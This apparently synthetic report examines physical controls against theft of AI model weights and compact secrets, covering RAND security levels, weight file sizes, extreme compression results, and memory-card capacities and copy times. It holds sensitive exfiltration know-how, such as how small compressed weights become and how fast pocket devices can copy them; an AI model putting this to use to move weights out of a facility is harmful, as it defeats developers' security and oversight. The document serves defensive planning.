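# Carried-object controls in AI facilities: stopping the theft of model weights and of compact secrets

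## Two things a thief can carry out of an AI facility

Carried-object controls are the rules and checks on what people bring into and take out of a secure space. The most familiar example is a guard checking bags at a building's exit. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have two assets of vastly different sizes to protect with these controls: the file of numbers that makes up a finished AI model, and the knowledge of how to make one, some of which fits on a sheet of paper.

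### Model weights and compact secrets

An AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, consists mostly of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model performs its task well. The adjusted numbers are the model weights. Developers save them in one or more files, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

RAND, an American research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why a thief would want such a copy. The weights embody the computing time, data and methods that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and needs only two more things. One is enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The other is the model's architecture,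 the structure that developers fix before training, which the thief might infer from the weights themselves. These prices are from 2024, but the gap between the cost of training a model and that of running a stolen one is so wide that a change in either would matter little. The developer also can't monitor a stolen copy or refuse the thief's requests. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

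A compact secret is any valuable secret small enough to photograph, write down or remember, such as a cryptographic key, a short piece of code or the list of settings for a training run. Many compact secrets are what a second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls algorithmic insights: new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems materially better, cheaper or easier to deploy. Some concern the training itself. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was an insight of this kind until its inventors published it. Others apply after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer further training. Still others make a finished model faster or cheaper to run. The definition excludes weights, raw data and anything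 already public.

A stolen insight helps the thief build models but cannot itself be run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of someone who obtained the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication. That person would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model they later trained. This would also have required computing power, data and engineers, and a thief without these might have had to sell the secret to someone who had them. Whether the theft of weights or of an insight is worse therefore depends partly on the thief's resources.

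Some insights are compact enough to explain in a few sentences, but others consist of a whole training pipeline, with tens of thousands of lines of code that no one could memorize.

### Bytes, rooms and checks at the door

Computers store information as bits, each a 0 or a 1. Eight bits make a byte, which holds about one letter of English text. A kilobyte is 1,000 bytes, a megabyte (MB) a million, a gigabyte (GB) a billion and a terabyte (TB) a trillion. Manufacturers label storage devices in these decimal units. Some operating systems count in powers of two instead, so a drive sold as 1 TB shows up as about 931 "GB".

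The weights of the largest models run to hundreds of gigabytes or to terabytes. A terabyte would hold more than 300 million pages of text, at 3,000 characters (3 kilobytes) a page. A training pipeline of 50,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, comes to only 2 MB, or one five-hundred-thousandth of a terabyte. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call large and complex insights inherently harder to steal, which is surely right if the thief relies on memory or a notebook. But size makes almost no difference to a thief with a storage device, because 2 MB fits easily on any modern drive.

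The two assets are also usually in different rooms. Weights are usually in the compute hall, the room that houses the servers that train or run models, while research methods are usually in the research office, where staff design, discuss and write the methods and the code. RAND recommends that developers keep weights only on servers, not on laptops, and one of its stricter benchmarks allows no more than 20 people to copy them. Research methods cannot be restricted this way, because the people who work on them have to know them. Traces of the methods end up on developers' hard drives, in internal documents and in chat messages, and the researchers carry the rest in their heads. Much of this work also takes place in homes, shared workspaces and conference venues, where there is no guard at the door.

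Model weights and compact secrets are not completely separate. Training code has to run in the compute hall, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A thief who takes the weights may therefore also get some of the secrets.

Several controls apply to what people carry between these rooms and the street. A device ban forbids personal electronics and storage media inside a space. In the version Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, people leave their phones, laptops, wearables and USB drives in secure storage outside and may bring in only company-managed devices. A narrower ban on removable media keeps USB drives and similar storage away from the systems that handle secrets, with closely monitored exceptions, but it doesn't cover phones with cameras.

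Exit screening is a search or scan of people and bags as they leave. The simplest form is a bag check, and a fuller version may add a clothing search or a walk-through detector. Guards look for hardware, drives, printouts and photographs. Screening is meant to catch a copy on its way out, whereas a device ban acts earlier by removing the means of copying.

Staff still need to work and sometimes to move data, so companies pair these prohibitions with approved tools, usually a laptop that the company owns, configures and monitors. A company may also keep its own storage media for transfers between its most sensitive areas. Two people handle the media together, and the contents are checked before and after the move.

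Many companies forbid staff to use their own devices for work. This rule controls which devices may connect to the company's network and systems, but it doesn't stop staff from carrying a phone into a room where secrets are written on a whiteboard.

### The size defence

RAND's 2024 report assumes that the most capable models take up terabytes of storage and will grow further, which makes it easier to monitor or prevent the copying of their weights. An asset's size defence is the protection it gets from being too large to move quickly or unnoticed.

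Sending a one-terabyte file over a network requires either a very fast connection or a long transfer, and both stand out against ordinary traffic. The defender can also slow a theft by capping the amount of data that leaves the servers. In one of RAND's examples, approved researchers may run any code they like on the weights, but each can take out only 1 GB of results a month. At that rate, one researcher would need 1,000 months, or more than 80 years, to take out 1 TB.

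The margin shrinks once people pool their allowances. Fifty accounts, the number in RAND's example, would need 20 months. RAND advises defenders to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, because a coarser or incomplete copy might be good enough for a thief. A tenfold reduction would cut the 20 months to two. RAND also proposes limiting the combined output of all users, for instance to 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. Most of the protection has to come from this limit, because fifty full allowances would total 600 GB a year, or 60 percent of a 1 TB file.

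RAND presents the premise as an assumption and supports the terabyte figure with an outside estimate of GPT-4's size. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to that work. RAND also cautions that the approach may stop working if much smaller models acquire dangerous capabilities.

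A cap on network output does not stop someone from carrying a storage device out the door. Against that person, the protection offered by the weights' size depends on how much the device holds, how quickly it fills and whether anyone can connect it to the weights.

RAND did not apply the premise to everything a developer owns. A model's architecture contains far less information than its weights, and RAND observed that it could leave over a network or in an engineer's memory. More people also need to know the architecture, because researchers and engineers cannot improve a model whose structure they do not understand. This was one reason RAND focused on weights, as the asset a defender had a better chance of protecting.

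The RAND report describes an isolated room where engineers may work freely with the weights, provided that the computers have no outside connection and no electronic storage enters or leaves. This design relies on the assumption that people can carry little information out in their heads or on paper. That assumption holds for a terabyte of numbers but fails for a new training method, which an engineer could remember or write down.

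Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues generalized the point. They found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, and noted that some of the most transformative insights lack any natural "size defense". One example is the transformer's attention mechanism, whose central formula fits on a single line. Participants in their workshop said that such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. RAND's summary of the report adds that a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen could also be enough. Eavesdropping or covert filming can therefore complete the theft of an insight, while in a theft of weights it would be at most one step in a longer operation.

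RAND based this finding on a targeted literature review and the judgement of 20 specialists, whom it consulted in a May 2025 workshop and follow-up interviews. The finding is not based on a count of thefts, and it includes no estimate of the share of valuable insights that are compact. Controls can be designed without that estimate, because a developer with even a few compact secrets needs some protection for them that does not depend on their size.

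### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each class with a security level that should withstand it. The levels for weights, which the 2024 report called SL1 to SL5, are now called weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each of which includes the measures of the corresponding weight level and adds more. A company may aim for different levels for its two assets, for example WSL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights.

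| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Typical attackers | Matching levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | WSL1, ISL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | WSL2, ISL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | WSL3, ISL3 |
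| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | WSL4, ISL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations | WSL5, ISL5 |

The match between levels and attackers relies on expert judgement and is looser towards the top. A system at one of the first four levels should "likely" thwart the attacker matched to that level, but for the fifth, RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim it would. In 2024, RAND thought the fifth level was not yet achievable for weights.

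For carried objects, the important boundary is between OC2 and OC3, because OC3 is the first class that includes insiders. An insider may have little money and no skill at breaking into computers, but already has a reason to be in the building. RAND's second level for weights does not account for insiders, although RAND names them among the biggest risks to a system protected only to that level. States can also get insiders by bribing or threatening an employee, or by training a candidate who then applies for a job. RAND warns that a recruiter can pose as anyone, so the employee may never learn who receives the material.

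Someone stealing model weights and someone stealing a compact secret look much alike at the door. Either could be an employee or a visitor with pockets and perhaps a bag, who also remembers some of what they saw inside. Which control stops which theft, given what such a person can carry?

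## How large model weights are

A thief who wants to carry a model out of a building needs a storage device that can hold its weights. The capacity required depends on how many parameters the model has and how many bits the developer uses to store each one.

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The division by 8 turns bits into bytes. Mistral Large 4, a language model from the French company Mistral, is a convenient example because it is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported their release on 29 October 2026. Mistral (2026) gives the total as 1.05 trillion parameters. Developers commonly store a parameter in 16, 8 or 4 bits, so the weights come to:

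- 1.05 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 = 2.1 trillion bytes, or 2.1 TB, at 16 bits
- 1.05 TB at 8 bits
- 525 GB at 4 bits

At 8 bits, each parameter takes up one byte, so a model with 300 billion parameters needs about 300 GB. The same model needs about 600 GB at 16 bits and 150 GB at 4 bits.

Mistral also advertises a much smaller number, 52 billion "active" parameters, which is easy to mistake for the size of the model. Like most of the largest open models, Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. Kimi K3, a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, chooses 16 of its 896 experts for each token (a word or part of a word), according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. The next token may need a different 16, so a working copy has to include all 896. The size of the file therefore depends on the total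 number of parameters, while the number of active parameters affects how much computing each token takes.

### Storing a parameter in 4 bits

Quantisation means storing parameters with fewer bits, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. Four bits allow only 16 combinations, so each parameter must be rounded to one of a few values. In NVFP4, a 4-bit format from the chipmaker NVIDIA, these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. The format also stores a number called a scale for each block of parameters, and the computer multiplies every value in the block by it.

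Suppose the largest parameter in a block is 0.12. With a scale of 0.02, the value 6 represents it, and the other parameters must round to 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 or 0.12. A parameter of 0.047 becomes 0.04, a tolerable error. If the block also contained a parameter of 1.2, the scale would have to be ten times larger. The smallest value above zero would then be 0.1, and 0.047 would become 0. NVIDIA warns that a single outlier can erase neighbouring values in this way.

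This rounding harms some parts of a model more than others, so a "4-bit" file usually averages more than 4 bits per parameter. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, and its 16-bit version takes up 1,121 GB, within 2 percent of what the formula gives. At exactly 4 bits it would take up 275 GB, but the file is 352 GB because NVIDIA kept the more sensitive layers at 8 or 16 bits. NVIDIA reports that the smaller version matches the original on nearly every benchmark, though the company was evaluating its own format.

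### The largest open models of late 2026

Moonshot called Kimi K3 the largest open-weight system in the world when it unveiled the model in July 2026, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits each. The download is only 1.56 TB (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026) because the model uses a 4-bit format. *Kimi K3, previewed* (hfviewer, 2026) listed that format among the model's specifications.

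Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives a size of about 610 GB for the 4-bit version of that model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, or 1.65 trillion by NVIDIA's (2026) count for the August version. NVIDIA describes the experts as stored at 4 bits and the other parameters at 8, so the size in the table is an estimate. The true figure is probably near the lower end, because the experts hold most of the parameters in a model of this kind.

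| Model | Parameters | Size at exactly 4 bits | Size of the 4-bit version | Average bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 1.56 TB | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 0.8 to 1.6 TB (estimate) | 4 to 8 (estimate) |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | about 610 GB | 4.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 275 GB | 352 GB | 5.1 |

The three known files are 11 to 28 percent larger than the formula gives at 4 bits. The formula is still accurate enough to judge whether someone could carry the weights in a pocket or bag.

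The number of bits per parameter matters much more. A model reaches a terabyte with 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each, but with 2 trillion at 4 bits. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* compares seven leading open models, which have from 320 billion to 2.8 trillion total parameters. Six of the seven would exceed a terabyte at 16 bits, but only Kimi K3 would at exactly 4 bits.

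The developers of the leading closed models, whose weights are secret, do not disclose the models' sizes, so any figure is an estimate. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes 1.8 trillion parameters for a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-4, which would take up 3.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter and 900 GB at 4 bits. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so this assumption is weak evidence about the sizes of closed models in late 2026.

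A model's parameter count can't be inferred from its performance either. In the comparison by Tom's Hardware, Kimi K3 scored 44 on a combined index of AI tests, and GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 42 with about a ninth as many parameters. A closed model that performs better than both could be larger than Kimi K3 or much smaller. A hypothetical closed model with 10 trillion parameters would take up 20 TB at 16 bits per parameter and 5 TB at 4 bits.

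### Why one model has several sizes

A developer usually has many copies of a model, and they differ in size. The largest are training checkpoints, which record the state of a model during training so that work can resume after a crash. (The industry also uses "checkpoint" for any file of finished weights, such as NVIDIA's 4-bit one.)

A training checkpoint may be much larger than the weights because it can also contain a record of earlier adjustments made by the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter. If a developer saves the parameter and both averages at 32 bits each, the checkpoint needs 12 bytes per parameter. For a model the size of Mistral Large 4, this would be 12.6 TB, six times the size of the 16-bit weights. That figure is an illustration and does not come from Mistral.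 Some optimisers keep only one average, and developers can store the averages with fewer bits, so the multiple varies between companies.

The optimiser's data in a checkpoint give the weights little protection, because a thief needs them only to resume training exactly where it stopped, not to run the model. A defender who assumes that a thief must move the whole 12.6 TB checkpoint therefore overestimates the amount of data sixfold, and quantisation can shrink the weights further.

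Checkpoints also accumulate. Each one contains a usable model, though an early one may be weaker than the finished product. For example, Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4 in early October 2026 and then trained it for three more weeks. Stanciuc reported that its score on a test of programming tasks rose from 28 to 41 percent over that period. A copy of the preview would have been as large as the final weights but less valuable.

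After training, a developer makes smaller versions of a model to suit the hardware. A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it, so storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces the number of chips needed. Mistral's previous large model, with 675 billion parameters, shows the usual range. By the formula, the 8-bit version for a server with newer NVIDIA chips is about 675 GB, and the 4-bit version for a server with older ones is about 340 GB. Mistral also offers a 16-bit version, which is about 1.35 TB.

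Sometimes the trade-off is between accuracy and speed. Mistral recommends the 8-bit version of its Small 4 model for the best accuracy and the 4-bit version for faster work with less memory, but warns that the 4-bit version performs worse on long texts. A company may also use different formats at different stages of training. DeepSeek published the base version of V4 Pro, which had not gone through the final stages of training, mostly at 8 bits. The finished version mixes 4 and 8 bits, according to the model card that FriendliAI reproduces, so its file is smaller.

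These are all published models. Closed developers don't describe their internal copies in such detail, but they have the same reasons to save memory. If a company keeps a 2.1 TB version on its training servers and a 610 GB version on the servers that handle customer requests, the size defence depends on the 610 GB version, because a thief could take that one instead.

Outsiders can shrink an open model further. Lautier reports that Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of other developers' models, offers Mistral Large 4 in "2-bit" files of 302 to 378 GB and a "1-bit" file of 233 GB. The labels again understate the size, since 233 GB is almost 1.8 bits per parameter. The 2-bit files would fit in the memory of a desktop computer with 512 GB, but Mistral's own 4-bit version would not. Lautier found no public measurement of how much quality these files lose, so it is unclear whether they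 would be worth stealing.

### How much further compression can go

Ordinary quantisation has to produce a model that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a file that is useless until further training repairs it. Brown and colleagues tested how small the weights can become under this looser condition. They assumed a thief who works over a network and has no physical access, but a smaller file is also easier to carry.

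The researchers compressed two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They then trained the compressed models further and tested them in two ways. The first was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing gives about 25 percent. The second was text loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

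| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU accuracy | Text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5% | 3.28 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5% | 3.33 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9% | 3.69 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4% | 4.27 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5% | 2.55 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5% | 2.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2% | 3.16 |
| Qwen2-7B | about 1.5 | 48.5% | 3.22 |

The smaller model, compressed to 1.15 bits, gave the best result. After further training on 1 billion tokens, compared with 7 trillion in its original training, it scored only 1.6 percentage points lower on MMLU than before compression. An existing compression method reduced the same model to chance accuracy at this size. Brown and colleagues also gave the same further training to a model with random weights, which scored 25.6 percent. The further training alone therefore could not have produced the result,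 and most of the model's knowledge must have survived compression.

The paper describes this as 16-fold compression without a loss of performance, but both parts of that claim are too generous. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about a 14-fold reduction. The text loss also rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so the compressed model typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did. An exam with four options per question can fail to detect this kind of damage.

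The larger model, Qwen2-7B, did much worse. At about 1.5 bits, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, losing nearly half of its lead over guessing. Brown and colleagues gave it only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model received. Longer training might have recovered more, but they did not test this. At 3 bits, their method had no advantage over the existing one, which scored 65.6 percent.

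Their most dramatic figure concerns Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to compress it to 0.1 bits per parameter, or 160-fold. This would shrink the model from 140 GB to less than 1 GB. (A file can use less than one bit per parameter if one stored value stands for a whole group of them.)

The evidence that a model would still work after this compression is indirect. Brown and colleagues compared the compressed weights with the originals and found that the average squared error stayed very low. They lacked the resources to fully evaluate the Llama model, so no one has shown that such a file could produce a working model. A low average error is not enough to show this, because a small error may do far more harm in one layer than in another, which is why NVIDIA keeps some layers of Nemotron at 16 bits.

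The tests on much smaller models are also inconclusive. Brown and colleagues write in the text of their paper that quality starts to drop steeply at around 0.1 bits, but in the graph's caption they put that point at 0.5 to 0.6 bits for a model with 70 million parameters and call the trend for larger models less clear.

At 1.15 bits per parameter, Mistral Large 4 would take up about 151 GB, which is a quarter of the size of the published 4-bit version and well within the capacity of a single memory card. But Mistral Large 4 has 700 times as many parameters as the model behind the 1.15-bit result, and nobody has tested whether that result carries over. Brown and colleagues note that the error in the weights tended to shrink as models grew, which would help a thief. The result for the only larger model they repaired and tested in full suggests the opposite, although its short training makes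 the comparison unfair. None of the models in their experiments was a mixture of experts.

The repair would also be harder. Training a model takes much more memory than running it, because the chips have to hold the optimiser's data as well as the weights. A thief with the four chips that Mistral recommends for its 4-bit version could run the stolen model but probably couldn't train all of it. A state or a rival developer could train all of it.

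Despite these doubts, 151 GB is a sensible figure for a cautious defender to consider. RAND advises treating weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, which gives a similar figure, 210 GB, when applied to the 16-bit version. Unsloth's smallest file is already close to that size.

Developers are unlikely to be able to make the weights much bulkier. Brown and colleagues tried to train a small model to resist compression, but its compressed size rose by only 3 to 10 percent. At that rate, the 151 GB would become 166 GB at most. Brown and colleagues had more success with a watermark, a hidden label in the weights that records when and where a copy originated. The label survived further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark cannot stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, but it may help a developer establish later which copy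 went missing.

### When a terabyte is the wrong figure

Some valuable weights belong to models with far fewer than a trillion parameters. Developers often use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. A distilled model with 30 billion parameters would take up 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The more of the larger model's ability it has, the more serious its theft would be. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled only from another model's answers usually perform significantly worse than the original. The developer, who has full access to the original, can presumably do better.

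Small models can come close to large ones even without distillation. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as V4 Pro. According to DeepSeek's model card, it reasons about as well as the larger model when given more time to think, but falls slightly behind on factual knowledge and the most complex tasks. At 4 bits per parameter it would take up about 142 GB, less than even the hypothetical compressed version of Mistral Large 4. A developer that relies on the size of its flagship model as protection against theft therefore has to assess separately what its smaller models can do.

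Adapters are smaller still. An adapter is a set of additional parameters that changes how an existing model behaves, for example by specialising it in chemistry, without changing the original weights. An adapter with 1 percent as many parameters as Mistral Large 4 would be only 21 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and many are far smaller. An adapter is useless without the base model, because it contains only the changes to that model.

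An adapter's dependence on its base model protects it only if a thief can't easily get the base model. If the base is a closed model, the thief needs its weights too, and their size still helps protect them. But if the base is an open-weight model, anyone can download the other 99 percent. The adapter is then the entire secret, and it's small enough to need the same kind of protection as the company's code. It's also possible to overestimate how sensitive a small file is because it contains model weights. Mistral publishes a small helper model with Small 4 that drafts the next few words for the main model to check. If a thief stole a similar file from a closed developer, they would have some model weights but not the main model.

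An incomplete set of weights is the hardest case to judge. In most language models, text passes through dozens of layers, each working on the output of the one before, so removing a single layer may damage everything that follows. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, but they do not measure how much less. Gaps might do less damage to a mixture of experts. If some of Kimi K3's 896 experts were missing, the model could still send each token through others. The results would be worse, though further training might partly repair them.

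RAND is more cautious about incomplete copies, which matter here because a thief who cannot carry out a whole model at once may take it in pieces. One proposed defence is to change the weights at regular intervals, without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces taken on different days do not fit together. Brown and colleagues got around this for a single layer, which they made work inside a smaller related model, but restoring a whole model proved much harder. The defence may therefore slow a thief down, but until someone measures what a partial copy is worth, a developer can't safely treat the first stolen piece as harmless.

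## How much a small storage device holds and how fast it fills

An 8-bit copy of Mistral Large 4 is 1.05 TB. A memory card smaller than a fingernail can hold it, but an ordinary card may take 1.5 to 10 hours to record it. A fast solid-state drive (SSD), the kind of storage inside most modern laptops, could record it in about nine minutes.

Capacity is the amount of data a device holds. Storage density is capacity divided by volume, here in terabytes per cubic centimetre (TB/cm³). Sustained write speed is the rate at which the device can keep writing data during a long transfer, in megabytes per second (MB/s). Capacity and density determine whether a device holding the weights fits in a pocket, and sustained write speed determines how long it has to stay connected to copy them.

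### Capacity and storage density

In April 2026, Lexar (2026) announced a 2 TB microSD card, the small format that fits phones, drones and handheld game consoles. A microSD card measures about 15 × 11 × 1 mm, according to the specifications Dong Knows Tech lists for a SanDisk model. Its volume is 0.165 cm³, so the density is:

2 TB ÷ 0.165 cm³ ≈ 12 TB/cm³

Memory cards and SSDs store data in flash memory chips, which keep their contents without power. Kioxia (2023), a Japanese manufacturer, reached 2 TB by stacking sixteen chips within a thickness of 0.8 mm. Each chip holds one terabit, or an eighth of a terabyte.

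Larger devices usually hold less data for their size. Sandisk (2026) offers up to 4 TB in the CFexpress format, a thicker card for professional cameras. StorageNewsletter's *IFA 2024* (2024) describes an 8 TB portable SSD from the Taiwanese company AGI. Data-centre SSDs hold far more, and Kioxia announced one of about 245 TB in 2025. The table uses typical dimensions for each format, and its stick-sized SSD is an illustration rather than a particular product.

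| Device | Capacity | Approximate size | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| microSD card | 2 TB | 15 × 11 × 1 mm | 12 TB/cm³ |
| Full-size SD card | 2 TB | 32 × 24 × 2.1 mm | 1.2 TB/cm³ |
| CFexpress card | 4 TB | 39 × 30 × 4 mm | 0.9 TB/cm³ |
| Stick-sized SSD | 2 TB | 70 × 20 × 8 mm | 0.2 TB/cm³ |
| Portable SSD | 8 TB | 100 × 70 × 7 mm | 0.2 TB/cm³ |
| Data-centre SSD | 245 TB | 100 × 70 × 15 mm | 2.3 TB/cm³ |

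The SSDs hold less data per unit of volume than the microSD card because their cases, connectors and circuit boards take up space. If the portable SSD were as dense as the card, it would hold almost 600 TB. Density alone is a poor guide to how much a thief could take. The data-centre drive is only a fifth as dense as the card, but it holds about 120 times as much and would still fit in a coat pocket.

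A single 2 TB card can hold the 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4 or the 1.56 TB download of Kimi K3. The 16-bit version of Large 4 is 2.1 TB, so it would need a second card. A 12.6 TB training checkpoint would fit on seven cards, which together take up little more than a cubic centimetre.

Cost is no barrier either. Sims reports in *SanDisk's new 2TB SD card costs $2,000* that SanDisk's 2 TB microSD cards sold for around $200 until a shortage of memory chips pushed the price close to $400 in 2026. Even the higher price is well within the $1,000 that RAND allows for an operation by its weakest class of attacker.

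Capacity stopped being an obstacle once a memory card could hold a quantised copy of one of the most capable models of its time. A 4-bit copy of GPT-4 would take up an estimated 900 GB, which fits on a 1 TB microSD card. Shops had been selling such cards for almost four years when GPT-4 came out.

### The delayed 4 TB and 8 TB cards

SDXC, the standard for today's largest ordinary SD and microSD cards, allows up to 2 TB. A newer standard, SDUC, allows up to 128 TB. SanDisk showed a 4 TB SDUC card in spring 2024, and Tom's Hardware's *Western Digital preps 4TB SD cards for 2025* expected it to go on sale in 2025. In August 2024, SanDisk announced a 4 TB microSD card and an 8 TB SD card, also planned for 2025, but the year passed without their release, according to Digital Camera World's *World's first 8TB SD and 4TB microSD cards are coming soon!*

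The cards reappeared in June 2026 at Computex, a trade fair in Taipei. Notebookcheck's *SanDisk’s first SD cards up to 8 TB (SDUC) are expected to finally launch* describes a poster of them at the stand of the SD Association, the industry body that sets the standards. Employees of several companies there said the cards would be out soon. SanDisk had no stand and told Notebookcheck it could not yet comment. Digital Camera World reported only that samples were almost ready to ship.

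The SD Association claimed in its outlook for 2026 that SDUC cards of several terabytes were "already shipping". TechRadar's *SDUC cards in multi-terabyte capacities are already shipping* reported that such cards were still hard to find in shops and suggested that the association might mean industrial customers. No Film School's *It Sure Sounds Like SanDisk’s World’s First 8TB SD Cards* (2026) also reported that the cards had not reached stores. As far as public reports show, neither the 4 TB microSD card nor the 8 TB SD card was on sale by mid-November 2026.

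Buyers will probably also need a new card reader. The SD Association's *How to prepare for the future of memory technology with SDUC* says that a device whose software does not support SDUC cannot start up the card, and it advises owners of existing readers to check for an update. Notebookcheck found that no reader on the market could handle the cards, though manufacturers showed suitable ones at Computex.

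In heise online's *First MicroSD card with 2 TByte storage capacity in a first test*, a 2 TB card from AGI worked in any reasonably recent reader and even in a camera from 2016. An old card reader inside an AI facility will therefore probably accept a 2 TB card, which can already hold the weights of Mistral Large 4, even though it may reject a future 4 TB card.

### How long a copy takes

The time needed to fill a device follows from a simple formula:

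time = size ÷ write speed

The 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4 is 1,050,000 MB. Lexar lists a maximum write speed of 180 MB/s for its 2 TB card. At that speed, copying the model would take about 97 minutes.

The same card's guaranteed speed is much lower. Many SD cards carry a "video speed class", a V followed by the minimum speed, in megabytes per second, that the card must sustain while recording. Lexar's card is in class V30, and at 30 MB/s the copy would take 9.7 hours.

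The table adds two smaller files, the published 4-bit version of Large 4 (610 GB) and the hypothetical version at 1.15 bits per parameter (151 GB). It also includes the nominal speed limit of UHS-I, the connection between most microSD cards and their readers. The SSD figures are based on an assumed speed of 2,000 MB/s (2 GB/s).

| Write speed | 1.05 TB | 610 GB | 151 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s (V10 minimum) | 29 hours | 17 hours | 4.2 hours |
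| 30 MB/s (V30 minimum) | 9.7 hours | 5.6 hours | 84 minutes |
| 104 MB/s (UHS-I limit) | 2.8 hours | 1.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 180 MB/s (Lexar's maximum) | 97 minutes | 56 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 2,000 MB/s (fast SSD) | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | 75 seconds |

Quantisation helps a thief because the smaller file takes up less space and less time to copy. With the most extreme compression here, copying would take under an hour and a half even at the V30 minimum write speed, though the compressed model might not be worth stealing.

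Extra capacity does not make a card faster. The upcoming 4 TB microSD card and 8 TB SD card are in class V10, according to TechSpot, and both use UHS-I. Filling the 4 TB card would take almost 11 hours at the UHS-I limit and more than four and a half days at V10's guaranteed minimum speed. A thief who wanted a 4 TB checkpoint quickly would do better to copy less data or use a different kind of device.

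### Why advertised speeds mislead

The largest number on a card's packaging is usually its read speed, but the time needed to copy weights onto the card depends on its write speed. *Need more phone or handheld storage?* (Horne, 2026) describes a 1.5 TB SanDisk card that reads at up to 195 MB/s but has only a V10 rating, which guarantees a write speed of 10 MB/s. Copying 1.05 TB onto the card at that guaranteed speed would take 29 hours, compared with 90 minutes at the advertised read speed.

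Reaching the advertised write speed also depends on the card reader. heise online's *The first MicroSD memory card with 2 TByte is on sale* explains that UHS-I nominally carries up to 104 MB/s, and that manufacturers exceed this with their own techniques, which work only in certain readers. Lexar's card also uses UHS-I, so its 180 MB/s presumably requires a suitable reader. With an ordinary one, the 97-minute write would take at least 2.8 hours.

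SanDisk's first 1 TB microSD card could write at 90 MB/s with special equipment but only at 60 MB/s over standard UHS-I (Shilov, 2019, *SanDisk's First 1 TB microSD Card Now Available*). Filling it would take about 3.1 hours at the higher speed and 4.6 hours at the lower one.

A copy can go no faster than the slowest part of the chain, which includes the drive that holds the weights, the computer's port and the card reader. Manufacturers measure their maximum speeds under favourable conditions. Kioxia says the 90 MB/s listed for its 2 TB card is the best result from its own tests, and does not guarantee it for any individual device.

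Many SSDs can slow down during a long transfer. They first write data to memory cells that store one bit each, which is quick. Once those cells are full, they write to cells that store three or four bits each, which takes longer. A short speed test can finish before the slowdown, but a terabyte copy may not. Heat can also slow a small device.

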